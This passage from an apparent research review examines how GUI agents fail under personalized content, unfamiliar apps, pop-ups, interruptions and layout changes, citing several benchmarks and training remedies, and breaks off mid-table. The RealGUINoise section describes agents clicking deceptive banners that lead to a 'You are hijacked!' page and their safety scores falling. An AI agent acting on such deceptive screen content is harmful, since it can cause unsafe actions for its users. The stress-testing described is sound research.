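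Within the personal steps, every agent did worse with personal targets than with common ones. This comparison is fairer because both targets appear in the same lists. But PAIR matches each user's content to their interests, so a gardener's feed contains several posts about flowers, and a personal target tends to have more lookalikes around it than a common one. Agents completed 46.6% of whole tasks with personal targets and 53.5% with common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

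The recorded mistakes fit this explanation. On Reddit, Qwen3-VL-30B opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to the one named in the instruction. On the video site Bilibili, GUI-Owl chose the wrong video even though the right one was already on the screen. Agents chose wrong items more often before the target came into view than afterward.

These failures can occur even if nothing on the screen was rare in training. An agent that opens the first plausible post will succeed for a user who follows one gardening forum but fail for a user who follows six. Park and colleagues built on this test to develop RePAIR, a training method that rewards success on the personal steps.

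### What real phone recordings can't show

Park and colleagues looked for the same effect in FingerTip 20K, a collection of recordings from people's own phones. They used 103,199 steps by 83 users in 102 apps and grouped consecutive steps on the same screen into 60,383 segments. An agent passed a segment only if it got every action right. On average, six agents scored 4.9 points lower on segments with user-specific content than on the rest.

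This resembles the PAIR result but cannot show that personal content caused the failures, because the two groups of segments come from different tasks and apps and may contain different numbers of steps. A longer segment gives the agent more chances to fail, whatever is on the screen. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for tasks, apps or length.

The group with personal content probably also has more crowded screens, because of how personal content is defined. A label counts as user-specific if only one user of that app has it, and numbers and times count too, so a screen full of text is more likely to contain at least one such label than a nearly empty one. This group is also by far the larger, with 51,761 segments. The recordings support the claim that agents often struggle on real personal screens, but PAIR is the better test of whether personal content causes the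 difficulty.

### Applications the agent has not used

Researchers have tested agents on unfamiliar software by keeping some of it out of the training data. Mind2Web (2023) has separate tests for new tasks, new websites and new domains. AndroidControl (2024) similarly tests agents on new phone apps and new categories of apps. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes a more recent test, AndroidWorld-Generalization, with three degrees of novelty: a known task with new details, a new type of task, and a new app.

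Testing an agent on a new app usually means giving it new tasks too, and these may be harder in themselves. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by keeping the goal fixed and changing only the app. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, pairs 100 task templates with 52 Android apps in 10 categories, giving 520 combinations, or about five apps per task.

Across 13 agents, success in the original app did not transfer reliably to other apps with the same function. A high score on a benchmark with one app per task may therefore mean only that the agent knows that app. Tran and colleagues also ran the agents with a list of subgoals that applied to any of the apps. Such a list provides a general plan but not the location of the settings in a particular app.

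The same goal can be harder in one app than in another, because one may need two taps and the other six. The comparison would be stronger if agents did worse in the new apps than in familiar ones even on goals that people found equally easy in both.

Experience with other software doesn't always help either. Ishmam and Marino trained some agents on data from a different set of websites, then on their own three. These agents did worse on the three sites than agents trained only on the three. By contrast, training Qwen3-4B on several versions of the same site had improved its results on a new version of that site. Ishmam and Marino argue that coping with a redesign and with a new website are separate abilities.

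### Finding a control or knowing what it does

An agent in a new program may fail because it can't locate a control, or because it doesn't know which control it needs. In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the second problem. Their 3,483 questions cover 292 applications on six platforms. When a question concerns a particular control, a box or dot marks it on the screenshot, so the model doesn't have to find it.

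| Question | o3 (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this control do? | 84.1 | 76.3 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| What state is it in (such as disabled or selected)? | 83.0 | 68.8 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Which screen will follow this action? | 74.8 | 67.1 | 51.7 | 22.2 |
| Is the task finished? | 69.5 | 64.1 | 16.2 | 38.7 |
| Which order of steps is right? | 95.5 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 55.3 |

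The stronger models usually identified what a control does, but they were less reliable at predicting an action's result or judging whether a task was complete. In one case, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro all confirmed that the Freeform app had been removed from the Mac's Dock, when a different app had been removed.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored lower on control functions than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. It scored 22.2% on predicting the next screen, no better than guessing among four options. Shi and colleagues suggest that training it to carry out tasks made it worse at answering structured questions. Its low scores may therefore reflect the question format as much as missing knowledge.

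The multiple-choice format probably overstates what other models know. On the interface questions, o3 scored 85% with answer options but only 55% to 57% when it had to answer in its own words. An agent using software gets no list of options. Shi and colleagues also don't report results separately for programs released after a model's training, so the questions measure knowledge of software in general.

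Two OSWorld tasks, which UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed in all of its 32 attempts, give clearer examples of missing knowledge. When asked to add a note to a slide, the model kept inserting comments and text boxes because it had not learned that the View menu opens the notes pane. When asked to turn comma-separated text into a table, it never chose the comma as the separator. The model completed both tasks after Shi and colleagues supplied the missing information, so it could find the right controls once it had that information.

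Such help made a smaller difference across OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.8% of tasks on its own, 28.2% with plans written by people and 30.8% with plans written by o3. Most tasks failed even with a plan, although a plan may not explain what individual controls do.

Shi and colleagues then turned 39 of their questions into small tasks. One question asked whether search results were restricted to Japan, and the matching task was to restrict them, which took a single click. Five general models completed 0% to 20% of the tasks whose questions they had answered correctly. Shi and colleagues attribute many of these failures to imprecise grounding, so locating the control seems to have been the larger obstacle for these models.

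None of the five models completed a task whose question it got wrong. Shi and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary for success, but the evidence is weak. Two of the models completed no tasks, and the other three succeeded so rarely that a few failures on tasks whose questions they got wrong would be likely anyway.

When an agent fails in a new program, giving it different kinds of help can distinguish the two causes. If it succeeds when the named control is marked on the screenshot, the problem was grounding. If it succeeds when told to open the View menu first, for example, but not where the menu is, it lacked knowledge of the program. An agent can sometimes acquire that knowledge by exploring the program before starting the task.

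## Pop-ups, delays and other unexpected screen states

Suppose a user asks an agent to submit a form, and a cookie notice appears over the Submit button. The agent has to close the notice before clicking Submit, whereas if a redesign had moved the button, it would only have to click at different coordinates. A model with perfect grounding could find the exact centre of the covered button and still fail, because the click would land on the notice.

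Other unexpected states also change the next action. The agent should wait if the page is still loading and click again if its last click had no effect. At a login page, it may have to ask the user for help. These situations mainly test planning and checking. In the crowded desktops of *WinDeskGround*, by contrast, clicking the target was still correct even though another window covered part of it.

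Most unexpected screen states are covariate shifts, since training data may contain few forms with a pop-up over them. Sometimes a pop-up appears between the screenshot and the click, so the screenshot doesn't show it. Checking the screen again just before acting helps.

### Seven disruptions in recorded tasks

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,318 tasks built from recordings of people using 392 websites and Windows programs. Two hundred of the tasks involve one of seven common disruptions, each with a prescribed response.

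| Disruption | Prescribed response |
|---|---|
| The last action had no effect | Report it, then repeat the action |
| A login page appears | Report that a person must log in |
| A CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) appears | Report that a person must solve it |
| An advertisement covers the page | Report it, then close it |
| A cookie notice covers the page | Report it, then accept the cookies |
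| The page is still loading | Report it, then wait |
| The network connection is lost | Report it |

At each step, the model receives the task, the current screenshot and its own earlier answers, and predicts the next action. It completes a task only if all its actions and click positions match the recording. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 302 ordinary tasks and 197 disrupted ones. Each cell below gives the result on ordinary tasks, then on disrupted ones, in percent.

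| Model | Correct actions | Correct positions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.4 / 28.9 | 62.3 / 61.8 | 21.6 / 4.7 |
| CogAgent-9B | 33.1 / 23.5 | 54.3 / 44.4 | 14.4 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 / 55.1 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 / 45.2 | 6.8 / 5.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 / 48.5 | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 0 |

The UI-TARS results are the clearest evidence that good grounding is not enough to complete tasks. The model found positions almost as well in the disrupted tasks as in the undisrupted ones, but it completed less than a quarter as many. In one task on the classifieds site 58.com, a login page appeared unexpectedly. UI-TARS tried to click "58.com" again, which would have led back to the login page in an endless loop.

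The size of the drop is less certain, because the two groups contain different tasks and the disrupted ones may have been harder even without the disruptions. The scoring is also strict. An agent that closes an advertisement without reporting it first doesn't follow the prescribed sequence, even though most users would be happy with the result.

The three general models completed almost no tasks in either group, so we can learn little about disruptions from their task scores. Their low position scores are also suspect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 4.8% of targets in a separate grounding test by Yang and colleagues, but hit 86.9% of the named targets on ordinary pages in *GUI-Perturbed*. A mismatch between coordinate systems is a likely explanation for the difference.

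General models chose the correct action more often in the disrupted tasks, and Yang and colleagues conclude from this that they are better at noticing abnormal situations. But general models also chose the correct action more often in the ordinary tasks. Disruption lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's action accuracy by 8.5 points and UI-TARS's by 6.5, and only GPT-4o's remained nearly stable.

### Interruptions in running apps

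*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that interrupts agents while they use real Android apps. It has 152 tasks in apps for everyday purposes such as shopping, navigation and video. The interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, app crashes, permission requests and update prompts.

After each action, the software reads the text on the screen and uses it to determine whether to interrupt. In a navigation app, for example, it shows a location request once it finds at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". If the agent accepts, the phone opens the settings page where the agent has to grant the permission. If the agent refuses, the app closes.

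A second program checks whether the phone is in the goal state, for example by looking for the word "Liked" in the description of a video's like button. The agent can therefore take detours and correct its mistakes, but it fails if it declares the task finished too early.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved. A model solved "lost" tasks only without interruptions and "gained" tasks only with them. These counts follow from the published percentages.

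| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Lost | Gained | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 | 23.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 | 11.2 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 | 32.9 |

Chen and colleagues measure robustness by the share of originally solved tasks that a model still solves when interrupted. This share was 73.8% for Gemini, 48.1% for UI-TARS and 39.6% for AgentCPM, a model built for phones. They conclude that training on interfaces teaches a model to perceive screens, while its ability to plan around an interruption depends on the base model.

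The gained tasks complicate this ranking. A battery warning is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of the 23 tasks that UI-TARS gained probably reflect variation between runs. The same variation would explain some of its 40 losses. Its net drop of 17 tasks is about the same as Gemini's. Chance could easily explain GPT-4o's 35 losses and 22 gains (p ≈ 0.11 in McNemar's test), but not AgentCPM's 55 losses and 5 gains.

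Success also depended on the kind of interruption. On tasks they could otherwise solve, Gemini and GPT-4o succeeded every time a permission request appeared. Such requests are common on phones, so these models may have seen many in training.

Many dialogs can also be dismissed easily. An update prompt usually has a "Close" button beside "Install Now", and agents tended to close it and carry on. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues left only the harder option, so the agent had to install the update and then find its way back to the task. Among tasks that the models could solve without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96.2% of them with both buttons and 41.3% with one. AgentCPM's success rate fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. Some of this drop comes from the extra steps, which give an agent more chances to fail even when it understands the dialog.

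### What a recording leaves out

In a recorded test, the software shows the next screenshot from the recording even if the agent's last action was wrong. An agent that would have been stuck in a login loop therefore moves on to the next step. The test can also count a sensible detour as a failure, because a recording usually contains only one route to the goal.

Live tests also show that an interruption can cause errors after it has ended. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to search for a book in the shopping app JD and put the first result in the cart. The app crashed after the model had typed the title. GPT-4o recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the title, when the search box contained a suggestion from the shop instead.

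Chen and colleagues attribute this mistake to the action history in the prompt, which recorded that GPT-4o had already entered the title. The model relied on that record instead of the new screenshot. A recorded test that inserts one picture of a crash and then resumes the original screenshots could not have revealed this error, because those screenshots would still show the title in the box.

### Forty-two everyday disturbances

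The phone interruptions in *D-GARA* are mostly dialogs and system failures. *RealGUINoise* covers a wider range of disturbances, from small fonts to misleading labels, and compares complete agent systems. Wu and colleagues built 207 tasks for it, 172 on the web and 35 on phones. They count 42 kinds of disturbance, although their appendix lists 39 for the web and 7 for phones.

Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted every compatible task three times on a clean screen and three times with a disturbance, taking at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

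Every agent did worse with disturbances. On the web, the relative losses ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 42.9% for WebVoyager. Self-Operating Computer, which solved the most web tasks both with and without disturbances, lost 16.6%. The two phone agents each solved 14 tasks (40.0%) on clean screens. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E solved 9, a relative loss of 35.8%, and AppAgent solved 3, a loss of 78.6%. These large percentages come from small numbers of tasks.

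Losses also varied by category.

| Category | Examples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading labels, regional dialect | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A CAPTCHA, menus that open only when the pointer is over them | 23.1% |
| Visual | Small text, a cookie notice | 16.0% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that under temporal and logical disturbances, an agent may recognise everything on the screen and still act on an outdated assumption. For example, it may assume that a page has finished loading because it clicked the link.

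The extreme cases fit this explanation. Blurring a page and removing its colour changed almost every pixel but caused almost no loss, presumably because the agent could still click the same button. A full-screen incoming call, which the agent has to deal with before it can continue, caused a loss of 100%. So did small notifications at the top of the phone screen and web pages embedded in other pages. However, each kind of disturbance had only about five tasks, so luck affects the results for individual kinds much more than those for the four categories.

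The categories are not strictly comparable because they contain different tasks. Only the logical category has no phone tasks, and the phone agents lost the most performance. Some temporal disturbances may also have made tasks practically impossible to finish. For example, one displays an error page whose retry button always leads back to the same error. The human trial of sample tasks before the experiment didn't cover every combination of task and disturbance.

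### Unsafe actions and longer routes

Disturbances also made agents more likely to do something unsafe. Wu and colleagues counted an attempt as safe only if it contained none of the unsafe actions or consequences they had listed for the tasks. Claude Computer Use's safety score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents, and the smallest relative drop among them was 3.2%. Both phone agents had perfect safety scores on clean screens, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E fell to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

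Part of this drop follows from the design of the test. Some disturbed pages contain a deceptive banner that leads to a page reading "You are hijacked!", which stands in for real harm. The clean pages have no such banner to click. The score also counts a single click on the banner the same as several serious errors, so it measures how often agents did something unsafe but not how much harm they would have caused.

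To compare the routes that agents took, Wu and colleagues calculated an action difference rate. It counts the steps that have to be replaced (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I) to turn the clean run into the disturbed one, and divides the total by the length of the clean run:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N_clean

If an agent needs four steps on the clean page and one extra step to close a cookie notice, the rate is 1/4, or 0.25. The agents' averages were much higher, between 0.79 and 1.34. When both runs succeeded, the average was still 0.81, or about four changes for every five steps of the clean run.

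A high rate doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Self-Operating Computer had both the highest rate and the highest success rate under disturbances, probably because it kept trying other ways to reach the goal. AppAgent had the lowest of both, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have given up early. Visual disturbances changed routes more than any other category (1.15) but caused the smallest loss of success.

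Like a flip rate, this measure needs a baseline, but Wu and colleagues report no rate for two clean runs of the same task, so we don't know how much of the 0.81 is due to the disturbances. The differences between disturbances are more informative. Among successful pairs, the rate was 1.60 for a pop-up with a tiny close button and 0.24 for a heavy shadow behind the text, which requires no extra action.

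### Ten steps, three attempts and a model as judge

The ten-step limit makes recovery look less successful than it might be in practice. In one shopping task, the agent had to search for a white dress but clicked a deceptive banner and landed on the hijack page. It opened the page's source code, searched it twice, returned to the shop and entered "white dress" in the right box, but by then it had used all ten steps. It might have succeeded with a limit of 20.

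One step in these systems can include several clicks or keystrokes, so an agent that combines actions can do more within the ten-step limit than one that performs them one at a time.

Best-of-three scoring, by contrast, can make losses look smaller. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% by this measure, a relative loss of 16.6%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, its chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 48% to 34%, a relative loss of about 28%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true loss is probably between these two figures.

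GPT-5.5 judged all the runs from their screenshots and logs. In a pilot study, it agreed with human raters on 94.4% of success decisions and 97.2% of safety decisions, but the raters were members of the research team. The judge's instructions also named the disturbance, so its assessments of clean and disturbed runs were not blind. Six of the seven agents used the same model as the judge, which might have made it more lenient towards them, but this would affect clean and disturbed runs alike.

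The judge also marked a task as solved if the agent performed the correct final action at any point, even if it made mistakes afterwards. This rule makes sense on saved copies of websites, where buttons such as "Place Order" often lead to an error. But a user would still have to undo those mistakes.

### When a single click stops working

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, avoided some of these limitations. They built ten working websites with 149 tasks and let agents take up to 100 steps. Scripts checked whether each run passed a series of checkpoints, so no model had to judge the result. Agents attempted every task once without disturbance and again under six kinds of disturbance. The table averages their results for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

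| Condition | Checkpoints passed (%) | Net drop (points) | Steps, models | Steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 53.9 | – | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Hidden and redundant elements in the page code | 49.9 | 4.0 | 63.5 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail 35% of the time | 46.2 | 7.7 | 66.5 | 10.3 |
| Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 45.8 | 8.1 | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, and the page says so | 31.3 | 22.6 | 87.0 | 7.8 |
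| Some clicks must be double clicks, with no explanation | 26.2 | 27.7 | 90.7 | 7.7 |

People passed every checkpoint in all conditions, so the disturbances did not make the tasks impossible. The results broadly agree with *RealGUINoise*, since changes in how the page responded caused larger losses than changes in how it looked. They also show that a short step limit and a model-based judge cannot explain all such losses. But the models used about 90 of their 100 steps when the page required double clicks, so many runs probably reached this limit too.

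Failed actions lowered the models' scores by a surprisingly small 7.7 points, which suggests that the models often detected the failure and tried again. At a 65% success rate per action, an agent that never retried would complete seven steps in a row only about 5% of the time (0.65 to the seventh power). Retrying doesn't help when a page requires a double click, because repeating a single click only selects the item again.

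The double-click rule without an explanation is a concept shift, because a single click that used to open an item now only highlights it. An agent can discover the new rule from the highlight, and people usually did so within one extra step. Displaying the rule on the page raised the score of Gemini-2.5-Pro by 10.5 points and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 10.1, but that of GLM-4.6V by only 0.3. All eight models still did much worse than on the undisturbed page.

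The order of the smaller losses is less reliable because it depends on how strongly Bai and colleagues applied each disturbance. They chose the 35% failure rate and moderate distortion. Pop-ups caused larger losses than distorted layouts on average, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost more to distorted layouts (13.4 points) than to pop-ups (12.7).

### Whether structured observations avoid the problem

A structured observation, such as an element tree, should help with some of these disturbances. The tree may name a pop-up's close button, however small the button is on the screen. If this were enough, agents that read the tree should lose little performance when only the appearance of a page changes. *RealGUINoise* roughly tests this, because its seven agents receive different kinds of input. The table shows their relative losses under visual disturbances.

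| Agent | Input | How it chooses a target | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text returned by its tools | Calls a tool | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot and element text | Element | 20.0% |
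| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Marked screenshot and element list | Element | 62.5% |

The results don't support a general advantage for structured observations. Browser-Use received the page structure and screenshots, yet it lost six times as much as Claude Computer Use, which received only screenshots. OpenManus received no screenshots and had the smallest loss, perhaps because some visual changes never reached it.

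Wu and colleagues suggest that structured information helps only while it matches what is on the screen. An element tree may still list the Submit button after a cookie notice has covered it. An agent that selects the button from the tree can then click the notice instead, even though its description of the button is accurate.

The three agents that choose elements also lost the most. This is only weak evidence that choosing coordinates is safer, since the agents also differ in their prompts, control software and platforms, and one uses a different model. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as exploratory. The phone results are especially uncertain because each phone agent had solved only 14 tasks on clean screens. With so few tasks, losses of 62.5% and 12.5% can only mean that AppAgent went from 8 solved tasks to 3 and Mobile-Agent-E from 8 to 7.

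*StressWeb* gave all its models both screenshots and the page's HTML, and they still lost an average of 8.1 points on distorted layouts and 10.9 with pop-ups. The HTML may have made these losses smaller, but Bai and colleagues did not run the same models without it to check.

Chen and colleagues ran two models on phones, once with screenshots alone and once with element positions from the phone's interface description as well. In both cases the model chose its action from the screenshot, so the positions replaced only the grounding step.

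| Model | Positions from | No interruption (%) | Interruption (%) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screenshot | 45.3 | 41.3 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Interface description | 80.3 | 68.4 | 14.8% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Screenshot | 56.6 | 19.7 | 65.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Interface description | 59.9 | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Exact positions raised both models' success rates in both conditions, by as much as 35 points for Gemini, but interruptions still caused failures. Gemini's relative loss was larger with exact positions. AgentCPM's was smaller, though interruptions still made it fail more than half of the tasks it could solve without them. The interface description gave AgentCPM the position of the button that would close a dialog, but the model still had to select pressing it as its next action.

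## Whether more varied training or stronger models remove the failures

Developers can respond to these failures by training an agent on more varied screens or by replacing its model with a stronger one. Experiments give some support to both approaches, although most change several things at once.

### The argument for varied training

Domain randomization means training a model on many randomly varied versions of an environment so that it learns to ignore the variation. The idea comes from robotics, where simulators can produce unlimited images with exact object positions, but those images look different from a real camera's. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variation, the real world might look to the model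 like one more variation. The detector located real objects with an accuracy of 1.5 cm, even when they were partly hidden or among distracting objects, and a robot could use it to grasp objects in clutter.

For a GUI agent, let x be a screenshot with its instruction and y the correct click. Let T_v be a random change to the page, such as a new button order, that moves the correct click along with the target. Training then minimises

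average over v of loss(model(T_v(x)), T_v(y)).

If Submit and Cancel are swapped on half of the training pages, a model that always clicks the lower right is wrong on half the pages. A model that reads the labels can be right on all of them, so training favours reading the labels.

This argument assumes that the random changes cover those users will meet. Training on thousands of colour schemes would not prepare an agent for a news site that hides its search box behind an icon. The argument also assumes that the model learns to ignore the variation rather than to detect traces of the program that produced it. If a script shuffles buttons but leaves odd gaps between them, a model could learn to recognise shuffled pages and treat them as a special case.

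### Thirty-five phones for training and ten for testing

In *B-MoCA*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) applied domain randomization to Android phones. They created 45 configurations that differed in app icon position and size, wallpaper, language and device type. They used 35 for training and the other 10 for testing.

Their screenshot agent was much smaller than today's. It took an image of 128 by 256 pixels as input and chose one of 385 actions: 378 taps on a fixed grid, four swipes and three button presses. It was trained to imitate 210 demonstrations by the researchers, who performed each of six tasks once on every training phone.

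On one task, opening the "add a language" page in the settings, the agent did clearly better after training on more phones. Its success rate on the test phones rose from 23% with 7 training configurations to 53% with 35. But the total number of demonstrations also rose, from 42 to 210, so the agent saw this task 35 times instead of 7. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of more demonstrations, an experimenter could compare one demonstration on each of 35 phones with five demonstrations on each of 7 phones.

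The 35 configurations did not cover everything the agent encountered in testing. On the language task, its success rate was above 90% on the training phones and below 60% on the test phones. Lee and colleagues found that it performed worst when an unfamiliar configuration severely changed the screen's appearance.

They also used reinforcement learning to train an agent to call 911 on a single phone. It earned the maximum reward on that phone but failed on a slightly different one.

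### Fine-tuning on altered web pages

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues tried the same remedy on websites. They applied their benchmark's changes (70% zoom, smaller text, and new styles with shuffled buttons) to training pages from Mind2Web, then fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the altered pages.

The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that takes relatively little compute and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix W it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, while B and A with r = 8 together contain only 64,000. The experiment set r to 8, and training adjusted about 3 million parameters, or 0.042% of the model's total.

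The table shows accuracy on unaltered pages and the net drop under zoom, averaged over instruction types and reasoning modes.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Accuracy, original pages (%) | Net drop under zoom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) | – | 63.3 | 5.5 |
| 6,500 examples, all changes | Not compared | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 examples, new styles only | Not compared | 63.1 | 5.7 |
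| 6,500 examples, small text and zoom | Not compared | 63.1 | 5.9 |
| 25,000 examples, all changes | 1 | 62.9 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 examples, all changes | 3 | 61.4 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 real examples from other collections | 1 | 62.9 | 5.6 |

None of the training sets reduced the drop by more than a tenth of a point, not even the one made up of zoomed pages and pages with small text. Accuracy on the original pages fell slightly. Each figure is based on 1,560 predictions, so most of the fine-tuned models gave only three to six fewer correct answers than the original model.

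The losses were larger in some conditions. After training on the large set, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% on zoomed pages with direct instructions, and by about 6 points on desktop screenshots in ScreenSpot-v2.

In Wang and colleagues' table, repetition appears to have mattered more than the quantity of data, although they conclude that more data made the damage worse. One pass through the 25,000 examples left accuracy at 62.9%, almost the same as with the smaller sets, and three passes lowered it to 61.4%. A model trained on the same altered pages three times has more opportunity to memorise them.

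They also suggest that the model learned artefacts of the altered pages, because its score fell more on the kinds of change it had trained on. The averages provide little evidence of this. After one pass, zoom lowered the score of the model trained on altered pages by 5.4 points and that of the model trained on real screenshots by 5.6.

### What the failed fine-tuning does not rule out

This experiment tested one inexpensive training recipe. Wang and colleagues say that this default method did not fix the failures, but they do not claim that training cannot fix them.

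In the robotics experiment, Tobin and colleagues trained their detector on random variations without first training it on real images. Wang and colleagues instead started from UI-TARS-1.5, whose training they list as including 18.4 million interface elements. Adding 25,000 examples and adjusting one in every 2,400 parameters may be too small a change to replace what the model had learned from that much data.

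The choice of examples may also have limited the benefit. Five of the eight versions in the large set were restyled, although restyling had barely lowered the original model's accuracy. Only one was zoomed. Wang and colleagues also filtered the examples with a larger model. If the filter removed pages that the larger model got wrong, it may have removed the hardest and most useful ones.

Varied training has produced gains with other methods. For example, in the experiment with six versions of three websites, a text-reading agent did better on the sixth version after training on the other five with written plans and reasoning.

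If smaller targets cause the drop in performance under zoom, even a much larger training run might not eliminate it. The model would then need sharper visual features or an enlarged crop, and training on more varied colours and button orders would help little.

### Rewarding success across users

Phones also vary from user to user. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on eight users' phones and evaluated it on ten other users' phones, using the test they had built with simulated phone apps.

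Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to reproduce 477 successful demonstrations. A reinforcement learning method called RePAIR then let the model attempt tasks itself and rewarded it for completing the personal steps, where on-screen content varies between users.

RePAIR compares four attempts at a time, usually two on each of two users' phones. Let r_jk be 1 if attempt j completes personal step k, and 0 otherwise. The software averages a normalised score over the personal steps:

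A_j = average over k of (r_jk − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards for step k. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its A_j is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a task has two personal steps. Both attempts for Anna complete the first step and both attempts for Ben fail it, which gives scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. All four attempts complete the second step, so it contributes zero. Averaged over the two steps, Anna's attempts each score 0.5 and Ben's each score −0.5. The model learns from this difference, but some of it may exist only because Anna's screen was easier.

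| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Conditions completed for all ten users (%) | Shared steps (%) | Personal steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5 | 22.5 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.1 | 20.0 | 92.3 | 71.9 |
| After RePAIR as well | 64.5 | 27.5 | 94.3 | 77.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning mainly improved the steps that look the same for every user, such as opening a menu. It raised average success but lowered the share of conditions in which the agent succeeded for every user. For example, if the agent succeeds for eight of ten users instead of five, the average rises even though the agent still fails for two.

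The decline is too small to show that fine-tuning made the agent less consistent. Out of 120 conditions, the count fell from 27 to 24, then rose to 33 after RePAIR. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that rise if it came from nine gains and no losses (p ≈ 0.004), but the evidence would be much weaker if it came from 15 gains and 6 losses (p ≈ 0.08).

The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from another experiment, in which Park and colleagues changed the number of training users but kept the number of attempts at 620. Training on eight users gave a success rate 8.6 points higher than training on one. The rate with one user was therefore about 56%, hardly better than the 55.1% from supervised fine-tuning alone. Unlike the B-MoCA result, this gain can't come from having more examples.

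Doubling the attempts raised success by a further 1.8 points with eight users but lowered it by more than 2 points with two or five. Repeated training on only a few users may have led the model to memorise their content. Each of these changes is fewer than 30 tasks out of 1,200, and a second training run might give a different pattern.

### Supervised or reinforcement learning

The two rows of fine-tuned results might suggest that reinforcement learning copes better with variation than supervised learning does. But the experiment was not designed to compare them, and the stages differed in several ways besides the training method:

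- RePAIR started from the model that supervised fine-tuning had already improved, so it had the benefit of both stages.
- The demonstrations covered only instructions that name their target. RePAIR also trained on instructions that describe it, which make up half of the test and are harder.
- Park and colleagues chose the 31 task types for RePAIR because five models had succeeded for some test users and failed for others. The test users' phones were not used in training, but their results influenced what the model practised.

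A fairer comparison would give supervised fine-tuning the same 31 task types, using the model's own successful attempts as demonstrations. Another control, ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only the finished task, would show whether the personal-step reward adds anything.

*GUI-Perturbed* also compares GTA1-7B with one of the fine-tuned models. Both started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and trained on data from the same five public collections. GTA1-7B, which learned from a reward for correct clicks, averaged 79.3% accuracy on the original pages, compared with 62.9% for the model trained with supervised LoRA. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that a click reward teaches spatial relations better. But their LoRA training could adjust only a tiny part of the network, so the click reward may not explain the whole gap.

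The reward also did not make GTA1 less sensitive to zoom. Its accuracy fell by 5.8 points on average, the same drop as for UI-TARS-1.5. Reinforcement learning on ordinary screenshots therefore improved accuracy on both versions of the pages without narrowing the accuracy gap between them.

### Whether stronger models lose less

A model that has seen more software and plans better might cope with unfamiliar screens without special training. Lee and colleagues tested three general models on all 131 of their tasks, using phones with increasingly large changes. The models received a text description of the screen and no demonstrations.

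| Model | Standard phone (%) | Icons moved and resized (%) | Wallpaper and language changed too (%) | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
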